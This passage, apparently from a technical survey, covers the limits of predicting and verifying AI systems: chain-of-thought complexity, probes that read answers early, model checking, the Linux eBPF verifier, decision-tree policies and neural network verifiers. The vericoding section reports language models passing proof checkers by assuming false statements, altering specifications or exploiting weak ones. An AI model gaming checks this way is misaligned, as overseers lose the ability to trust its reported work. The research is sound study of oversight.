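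Transformers can also add serial steps without writing text. Looped transformers, for example, send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such loops can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. A developer who replaced a written chain with a loop would therefore keep the serial steps but no longer have a written record of them.

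### Why no general shortcut is likely

A fast parallel method for predicting the conclusion of any polynomially long chain of reasoning by a transformer would prove that P = NC, which most computer scientists believe, without proof, to be false. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that some transformer can predict Rule 110 with a chain of polynomial length. A method that found the conclusion of any such chain within these time and processor limits would therefore predict Rule 110 just as fast. Because predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, this would put every problem in P in NC.

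For a single processor, the time hierarchy theorem limits shortcuts without relying on a conjecture. A chain of t tokens can simulate a Turing machine for t steps, and for some of these machines no method can find the answer in much less than t steps. Running the transformer takes about t² operations, because it computes attention over all the earlier tokens for each new one. A general shortcut might therefore reduce the number of operations from about t² to about t, but not much further.

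### Eight reorderings in three rounds

Some long processes do have parallel shortcuts. Suppose three cups stand in a row in the order ABC, and someone follows the instructions s, t, s, s, t, t, s, t, where s means swap the first two cups and t means swap the last two. Following them one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA, BCA, BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

One reordering followed by another is also a reordering, so we can combine instructions before we know where the cups are. In the first round, we combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. The first and last pairs are both s then t, which moves the first cup to the end. The two middle pairs, s then s and t then t, change nothing. In the second round, the first two results combine into "move the first cup to the end", and so do the last two. The third round combines these into "move the first cup to the end, twice", which turns ABC into CAB.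 A thousand instructions would take ten rounds.

Combining instructions in pairs saves time only if several people share the work. Eight instructions need seven combinations, and a thousand need 999, so someone working alone gains nothing. The shortcut for x → 5x + 3 also reduced the total work, because every step was the same. All the pairs in a round were therefore identical, and we had to work out only one of them, which is why thirty doublings could replace a billion steps. In a text, the symbol usually changes from step to step, so combining in pairs reduces the number of serial steps but not the total work.

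Combining steps in pairs also requires a process with few states. To combine two steps without knowing the current state, we need to work out what they do to every possible state. Three cups have only six arrangements, but a chain of thought acts as a memory that grows with every token, so it soon has far too many possible states to list.

### Shortcuts that transformers learn

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can follow any finite automaton for T steps with a number of layers that grows only like log T. Their construction combines steps pairwise, much as with the cups. Many automata need even fewer layers. For example, a single layer can compute whether a text contains an odd number of 1s, because attention can count the 1s at all positions together and the MLP can then convert the count to odd or even. But no fixed number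 of layers is enough to track reorderings of five objects over sequences of every length, unless TC⁰ is larger than most theorists think.

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such shortcuts by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata. Each transformer read 100 random symbols and output the automaton's state after each one. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs was over 99 per cent accurate on new sequences for every automaton. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise all the possible inputs. Training was unstable, however, and many runs did much worse than the best. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports a more mixed result for automata that attach numbers to their transitions. On sequences of 64 symbols, training reached the target error for more than half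 of these automata, and the number of layers needed did not always match the six that the theory suggested.

The learned shortcuts broke down on unusual inputs. Liu and colleagues had trained the odd-or-even networks on sequences in which about half the symbols were 1s. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from half, and on sequences longer than those in training. This is probably because the network counts the 1s first and has learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts that appeared in training. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, stayed perfectly accurate on these tests, as did a transformer trained to write out each state and attend mostly to recent tokens.

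A description of a trained model's task is not always enough to predict its behaviour. The odd-or-even rule predicts the shallow network's output almost perfectly on ordinary sequences but badly on a sequence that is nearly all 1s. Predicting the network's errors on such a sequence requires knowing which method its weights carry out.

### Asking about every possible input

Safety questions often concern all inputs at once, such as whether any message would get past a filter. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given encoder accepts any text. Encoders in their setting read a text and return a single verdict without writing anything. Many checks reduce to this question. Suppose a filter should accept only messages in which every key is followed by a permitted value. We can verify this by searching for an accepted message that breaks the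 rule.

An encoder finishes on every text, but in an idealised setting, whether it accepts at least one text is undecidable. A text can be a record of a computation, and an encoder can check that each line of the record follows from the previous one and that the last line is "halt". It then accepts some text exactly when the computation halts. Sälzer and colleagues use a tile-fitting puzzle, which can represent computations in a similar way. Their proof assumes that attention considers only the highest-scoring positions and that the encoder can represent position numbers of any size. The question stays undecidable if precision grows only like the logarithm of the text's length.

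The problem becomes decidable if we limit the length of the text or give every number in the encoder a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. But Sälzer and colleagues proved that, with fixed precision, it is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may represent positions in any way. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and no algorithm solves a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time. For encoders whose representation of positions repeats at regular intervals, a common choice in practice, they proved only that the problem is no harder than NEXPTIME.

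Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, found that even a very limited kind of transformer, in which attention copies from exactly one position at a time, is hard to check. With fixed precision, such transformers can recognise only some of the patterns that finite automata can. Yet deciding whether one accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Known methods for EXPSPACE-complete problems take doubly exponential time.

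A small transformer can describe an enormous text. For example, it can accept only texts that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, by checking that each number is one more than the last. With n digits, the shortest accepted text has 2ⁿ entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues extended this idea to texts whose length is doubly exponential in n. Even for n = 10, the number 2^(2ⁿ) is greater than 10^308. A search for an accepted text could therefore run for a very long time without finding one, even though one exists.

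The proofs construct these difficult transformers by hand, and nobody has shown that a trained spam filter resembles them. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their result applies only to methods that are both sound and complete. A method that sometimes returns no answer can still prove useful bounds for a particular network. The argument from P and NC has a similar gap, because it concerns chains of unbounded length, while any given model has a maximum length. The model may also use many of its tokens to restate the question or explain an answer that was already settled, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

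### Reading the answer before the chain ends

Several research groups have trained probes, small predictors that take a network's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and position while it runs. In 2025, for example, Zhang and colleagues trained a small MLP to predict whether a model's intermediate answer was correct and used its predictions to stop the chain of reasoning early.

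Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict a model's final answer from its activations before the chain of thought began. They used five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and four sets of yes-or-no questions. For each model, they recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning on 500 training questions. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the average for those it went on to answer "no". For a new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction of that difference.

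This simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more for every model on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sport. It did worst on logical deduction, such as working out which of three books is on the left, scoring between 0.69 and 0.88. Cox and colleagues think that the models work out these answers during the chain, which helped accuracy more on this task than on the others. That explanation doesn't fit the smaller Gemma model, which answered about 62 per cent of the deduction questions correctly with or without a chain, yet the probe still reached only 0.69. The model's answers may have been close to guesses.

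An answer that a probe can read early may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a chain containing a mistake, the models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probe was almost perfect. The probe therefore predicts the answer a model will give after its usual reasoning, and the prediction can fail if the chain contains something unusual.

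Models trained to reason at length seem harder to read at the start. For GPT-OSS 20B, the only such model Cox and colleagues tested, the probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout the chain. Their probe learns how much weight to give the activations at each token so far, and predicts which of four options the model will finally choose. They trained it on questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, and also tried it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

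For DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final choice with 88 per cent accuracy on new MMLU-Redux questions. That figure averages over all positions in the chain, including those near the end, where the text may already state the answer. It also somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy, because it comes from the layer and training settings that did best on the test questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the average was 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually along the chain, about as fast as that of another language model that read the chain so far and guessed the final choice. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was much more accurate than that model early in the chain.

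Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to cut chains short. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. This reduces the number of serial steps, but the model still has to run until the probe becomes confident. The probe also estimates only one letter and doesn't predict the text in between.

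On some tasks, probes can barely predict a model's decision until the end of its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain. A probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.63 for a predictor that used only the text. At the end, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, but by then the model had written its explanation, and the activations may just encode what the explanation says.

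A probe can fail even when the activations contain the answer. Boppana and colleagues tested a simpler probe that read the activations at only one token at a time, and it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 32 per cent accuracy, which is close to guessing. Their probe that combined many tokens reached 88 per cent on the same chains.

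## Programs restricted so that they can be checked

Training determines a network's weights, but a programmer can choose to write only programs that are easy to analyse. Engineers have done this for decades where failures have serious consequences. They restrict what the programming language can express so that a computer can prove facts about every run of the program.

### Checking every state

Model checking proves properties of a system with finitely many states by examining every state that the system can reach. Consider the lights at a crossing between a main road and a side road. Each light is red or green, and a request bit becomes 1 when a car is waiting on the side road, which makes 2³ = 8 possible states. The system starts in the first state below and follows these rules:

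| Main light | Side light | Request | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | red | 0 | nothing, or a car arrives and the request becomes 1 |
| green | red | 1 | the main light turns red |
| red | red | 1 | the side light turns green and the request returns to 0 |
| red | green | 0 | the side light turns red |
| red | red | 0 | the main light turns green |

The checker begins with the starting state, adds every state that can follow it, and does the same for each new state until it finds no more. It finds only the five states in the table. The three it never reaches are the two with both lights green and the one with the side light green while a request is waiting. The lights are therefore never green together, no matter when cars arrive or how long the system runs. The table also shows that the side light turns green two steps after every request.

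The same search finds faults. Suppose the programmer had let the side light turn green on a request without first turning the main light red. The checker would reach a state with both lights green in two steps, and it would print those steps as a counterexample.

Each added bit doubles the number of possible states. A second request bit makes 16, and a six-bit countdown timer raises that to 1,024. The checker needs to consider only reachable states, but *Symbolic model checking*, a tutorial for the model checker SMV, notes that the work still tends to grow very fast with the number of variables. This growth is called the state explosion problem.

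In *Model Checking*, the computer scientist Edmund Clarke recalls proposing model checking in the early 1980s with his students Allen Emerson and Prasad Sistla, while Joseph Sifakis and Jean-Pierre Queille independently developed a similar method. The running time of a 1983 algorithm grew only in proportion to the number of states and the length of the specification. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994) reports that the algorithm's inventors used it to verify a communication protocol with 20 states.

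Later tools store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram instead of listing the states one by one. The diagram is a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. For example, 2⁹⁹ states of a 100-bit system contain an odd number of 1s, but the diagram for this set needs only 199 tests, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. However, Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers being multiplied. The explosion is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, although model checkers now verify some systems with astronomical numbers of states, as Clarke explains in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*.

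### Languages in which every program stops

Some languages accept only programs that are certain to finish. The programmer must either repeat an action a fixed number of times or name a quantity that shrinks with each repetition and cannot shrink for ever. For example, a function can turn a list of binary digits, lowest digit first, into a number by taking the first digit and adding twice the value of the rest. The list 1, 0, 1 gives 1 + 2 × (0 + 2 × 1) = 5. Each repetition works on a list that is one digit shorter, and no list can have fewer than zero digits, so the function stops. In the verification languages Dafny and Verus, the programmer can state the shrinking quantity in a "decreases" clause, and the tool proves that it shrinks.

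These languages cannot express every program that stops. For example, none can express an interpreter for its own programs. If one could, we could write a program in it that, given its own text, returns one more than its own result. This is the same kind of contradiction as in the proof about halting.

Programmers can often work around this with a step limit, like those on language models and agent programs, but any program that has not finished in time then fails with an error. Knowing that a program will stop is not enough when time matters, because a loop that runs 2¹⁰⁰ times also stops eventually. An operating system that runs other people's programs needs a tighter limit.

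### The Linux verifier

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has complete control of the machine, so an error in it can crash the computer or expose its data. Linux nevertheless lets users load their own small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. They do this through eBPF, a system that has been part of Linux since December 2014. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the verifier that checks every program when a user loads it. The verifier tries to prove that the program stops and touches only memory it is allowed to use, but it does not check whether a traffic filter blocks the right traffic.

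The verifier follows every path through the program and simulates each instruction, according to the kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*. For each number, it stores a range of possible values and a record of which bits are known, instead of an exact value, so one pass along a path can cover a huge number of inputs. The first versions rejected all loops, but since Linux 5.3 (2019), the verifier accepts a loop if it can prove that the loop ends.

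According to *bpf design QA*, another page of the documentation, the verifier gives up after exploring one million instructions, counted over all paths, and an unprivileged user's program can have at most 4,096 instructions. A sequence of 20 two-way branches already has over a million paths, and the verifier has to explore them all unless it can recognise that some lead to equivalent states. It also works through simple loops one repetition at a time, so it can reach the limit on a plainly harmless loop. *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* reports on a developer's work on a better method, presented at a 2026 conference.

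The verifier rejects some safe programs, as the theorems on undecidability require. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − u, so the second ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest and nothing overflows. But the verifier stores the second record's starting point and length as separate intervals, each from 0 to 800. It adds them, gets 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program. The interval calculation for x → μx(1 − x) failed in the same way.

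In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied why the verifier rejects programs. They collected 936 cases from online questions, bug reports, code changes and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on one version of Linux. In 191 of these, the program had a real bug. The other 44 programs were correct as written, and the compiler was at fault in 18 cases, the setup in 14 and the verifier in 12. The cases came largely from people who had asked for help or published a fix, so these figures don't give the share of all safe programs that the verifier rejects.

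Developers spend considerable effort on getting the verifier to accept safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made for this purpose. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and the developers of one project had to split their code into seven programs. Many programs pass only if the compiler uses a particular optimisation setting. Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that new versions of Linux "can and do break existing BPF programs". It can be hard for a programmer to predict whether the verifier will accept a program.

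Some of these rejections are avoidable because the verifier found the unsafe operation in a branch that no run can take. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) proposes checking whether any value in a number's interval matches the digits the verifier is certain of. If none does, no run can reach that point and the verifier can skip the branch. The modified verifier accepted all five safe test programs that the standard one had rejected, and the two gave the same verdict on 5,563 other test configurations.

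### Letting someone else find the proof

A more ambitious remedy is to let a program outside the kernel look for the proof. When a check fails, the verifier writes a formula stating that a run takes this path and breaks the rule. An outside solver tries to derive a contradiction from the formula, and the kernel checks each step of the derivation. For the 800-byte buffer, the derivation has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step shows that u + (800 − u) equals 800, a fact that was lost when the verifier tracked the values as intervals. Finding a derivation can take a long time, but checking one is quick, and the kernel does not have to trust the solver. Systems of this kind have accepted thousands of safe programs that the verifier alone had rejected.

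The kernel must still trust the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in the checker of one such extension, the eBPF Certificate Framework, which has about 5,000 lines of code. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, and some of its algebraic rules were wrong. They showed that an attacker could forge a derivation and get an unsafe program past a safety check. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a derivation only if the formula is contradictory. Keel starts with two counters proportional to the size of its input and reduces them before every loop and memory request, so it always stops within a time proportional to that size. It was also 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Its guarantee still depends on the verifier writing down the right formula and on the C compiler working correctly.

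Some errors in how the standard verifier tracks values have led it to accept unsafe programs, but most eBPF vulnerabilities arise elsewhere. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combined kernel fixes, automated test reports and public vulnerability records. The largest share of problems were in the kernel code that supports eBPF programs while they run, such as code that manages memory and simultaneous access to data. Fewer were in the verifier or the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine instructions. A correct proof about a program therefore does not protect the kernel from errors in the surrounding code.

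### Turning a trained policy into a decision tree

Restricted programs can also replace trained networks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each state is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that uses such a network to train a decision tree. The tree selects an action through a series of tests, each of which checks whether one number is above a threshold.

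VIPER works in rounds:

1. Let the current policy play, starting with the network itself, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Draw examples from all the states collected so far, favouring those where the network's reward estimates indicate that a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to these examples and let it play the next round.

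At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The examples must include states from the trees' own play, because the trees' mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely visit. Giving more weight to states where a mistake does more harm also keeps the tree small. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored the maximum of 21. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

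Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that this tree always wins because they had no exact description of how objects move in the Atari game. They therefore wrote a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so the ball can travel down and back up within 40 steps. If every start in the upper half of the screen brings the ball back there within 40 steps, the same is true from each new position, and the paddle never misses. The tree and the ball's motion can both be written as linear inequalities, so an automated solver could search for a start from which the ball doesn't return in time.

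The solver found that a tree with 31 nodes could lose, even though it had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others. The proof covers only the tree, so the guarantee is useful only if the tree replaces the network.

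They also measured how far the inputs to a Pong policy can change before its action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same game, a leading verification tool of the time took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

The trees performed only slightly worse than the networks on these tasks. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189. The researchers reported no safety proof for that tree. Their trees took a few measurements as input, such as the position and speed of the ball. A robot with a camera would need another program to extract such measurements from images, and the proof would not cover that program's errors.

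*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that large trees are also hard for people to follow, although a computer can always list the exact conditions that lead to an action. Such a list is enough for a proof, but not for an engineer to judge whether the policy makes sense.

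### Extracting code from a network

VIPER learns only from a network's behaviour, not its internal workings. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the algorithm inside the network and write it as a Python program. Their method, MIPS, is a form of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out. It works on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each item to the next.

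MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on test data, and rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. It then records the hidden states on many inputs. If the hidden states fall into tight clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as one state, which turns the network into a table that gives the next state for every state and input. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

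For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry. At each step, the program that MIPS extracted takes the two input digits and the old carry. It sets the new digit to 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry to 1 if at least two are. This is the method of addition taught at school. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds all binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set.

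MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The 62 tasks included only those on which some network reached perfect accuracy, so in all 30 of its failures MIPS could not extract an algorithm from a network that worked. For instance, it could not extract addition in any base from 3 to 7. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities and its states did not form clusters.

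Even a correct extracted program can be hard to understand. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced a clean program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the step that simplifies the weights, its program for the same task had five tangled update formulas and starting values such as 198 and 483.

### Programs that language models write and prove

A language model can also write a checkable program directly, together with a proof that it meets a specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding*. One of their tasks is again to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum of the inputs. The model writes the program and whatever the proof needs, and a proof checker accepts them or returns error messages. Because the checker examines only the finished program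 and proof, the guarantee that the program meets its specification holds even if the model that wrote it is unpredictable.

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Nine language models had up to five attempts at most tasks, with the error messages from one attempt available for the next. The main results were:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
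|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny finds much of the proof automatically and calculates with whole numbers of any size. Verus also automates proofs, but checks Rust programs, where a number can grow too large for its storage. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof in more detail. Arithmetic on very large numbers was difficult in all three languages. At least one model solved 48.4 per cent of these tasks in Dafny, but only 12.9 per cent in Lean and 4.8 per cent in Verus.

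Models have improved quickly at the easier job of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs. The best result on one set of 782 programs rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. Better models now exist than those tested, so all of these figures probably understate what is now possible. But most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, far less than a typical application.

In a 2026 test, Zheng and colleagues gave language models 75 eBPF programs to repair, and counted a repair only if the Linux verifier accepted the program and it still worked as intended. Using the verifier's messages, Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion weights, repaired 22 programs at the first attempt, and GLM 5.2 repaired 28. The messages show where the verifier stopped, which is often not where the program went wrong. When the researchers supplied a diagnosis of where the proof had failed, each model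 repaired 38. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026.

A model can also pass the checker without doing the intended work. Some proof languages let a programmer assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues rejected answers that used such tricks and prevented the models from changing the specifications. Weak specifications were harder to rule out. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification for sorting that requires only that the output be in increasing order. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers and judged that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language.

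## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

A verified program or decision tree can replace a network in some tasks, but most AI systems still run the network itself. Test runs cannot prove that the network's output stays within a bound for every input in a region. A verifier can prove this by passing the whole region through the network at once and tracking limits that are certain to contain every value the network can compute from those inputs.

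### Intervals, lines and cases

The small network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), shows how this works. If x can be anything from 0 to 2, the true range of the output is 0 to 1.

Interval propagation stores only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. If x lies between 0 and 2, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives −1 to 2, which is a correct bound but three times as wide as the true range. The difference can never be −1, because no x makes ReLU(x) equal 0 and ReLU(x − 1) equal 1. The intervals don't record that the two terms depend on the same x, which is also why the Linux verifier rejected the safe program with the 800-byte buffer. Interval propagation takes only a few times as much work as an ordinary run, but each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates,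 so the bounds for a deep network are often too wide to be useful.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is x. The other ReLU is undecided, meaning that its input, x − 1, can have either sign. It never rises above the line x/2, which meets its graph at x = 0 and x = 2, and it never falls below the line a(x − 1), for any slope a from 0 to 1. The output, x − ReLU(x − 1), is therefore at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never below 0, and at most x − a(x − 1). With a = 0 the upper bound is x, which can be as high as 2. With a = 1 the upper bound is exactly 1, which gives the true range of 0 to 1. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

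The lines do not always give tight bounds. If x can be anything from −1 to 2, the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative, and the best lines give a range of −1/3 to 4/3, although the true range is still 0 to 1. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, calculates bounds for each, and divides again only where the bounds are still too wide. Here, a single split at x = 0 gives the true range. Below 0 both ReLUs give zero, so the output is 0, and above 0 the lines give 0 to 1 as before.

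For the original region, from 0 to 2, we could split at x = 1 instead of using the sloping lines. As in the earlier proof by cases, the output is then x in the first case and x − (x − 1) = 1 in the second. Intervals alone would still give bounds of 0 to 2 in the second case, so the verifier has to keep x as a symbol as well as split the region.

Once a case settles every ReLU, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs, and its exact range is easy to compute. With exact arithmetic and enough time, branch and bound therefore answers every question of this kind about a ReLU network. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so ten give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases because settling one ReLU narrows the bounds on later ones, which often settles them too. If a network has only a few inputs, splitting the range of an input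 is usually better than splitting on a ReLU. For an image with thousands of pixel values, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs.

The same methods work for classifiers, which compute a score for each class and choose the highest. To prove that a network recognises a stop sign under any small change in brightness, the verifier shows that the "stop sign" score minus the score for any other class stays above zero.

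### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, the dedicated tools for this problem could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified much larger networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system originally stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Its developers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

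Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a given property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows their values to violate the ReLU function at first, and corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. If no case has a solution, the property holds. The researchers found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

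Reluplex proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs for all 42 networks took about eight hours for one kind and three and a half for the other. Reluplex also proved a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about four and a half days in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

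When checking a further property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's advice contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. A different property failed on 35 networks because the specification was wrong. The researchers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, since the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

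Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case. Their proof translates logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause true. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, a network can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of these outputs over all the clauses equals the number of clauses only if the choice solves the puzzle. A fast method for proving that the sum is always lower would therefore also be a fast way to identify puzzles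 with no solution.

The proof must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, but the formula Katz and colleagues used for this accepts 0.5. One fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero. For x from 0 to 1, this expression is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it equals zero only at 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer. NP-hardness is still milder than the worst cases for transformers, and we can't infer from either how hard any particular trained network is to verify.

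### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Most teams chose a machine with one graphics processor.

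α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It combines branch and bound with linear relaxation, adjusting the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. In 2026 it solved 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT was third on points and solved 2,679. A deliberately simple entry that looked for counterexamples and computed linear bounds, but never split into cases, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs therefore seem to have needed splitting or tighter bounds than the simple tool could compute.

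The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. Three tools answered all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware accounts for part of this improvement, but the verification methods are also much better.

The networks in the competition ranged from a synthetic test network with about 100 weights to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The difficulty of a question depends on the size of the region as well as the number of weights. One set includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The questions about VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values. On two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of 200 questions in at most 100 seconds each. The team that supplied those questions had removed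 the images that a basic method could verify. Such choices affect all the percentages, so the winner's 94 per cent does not mean that it could answer 94 per cent of all possible questions about networks of these sizes.

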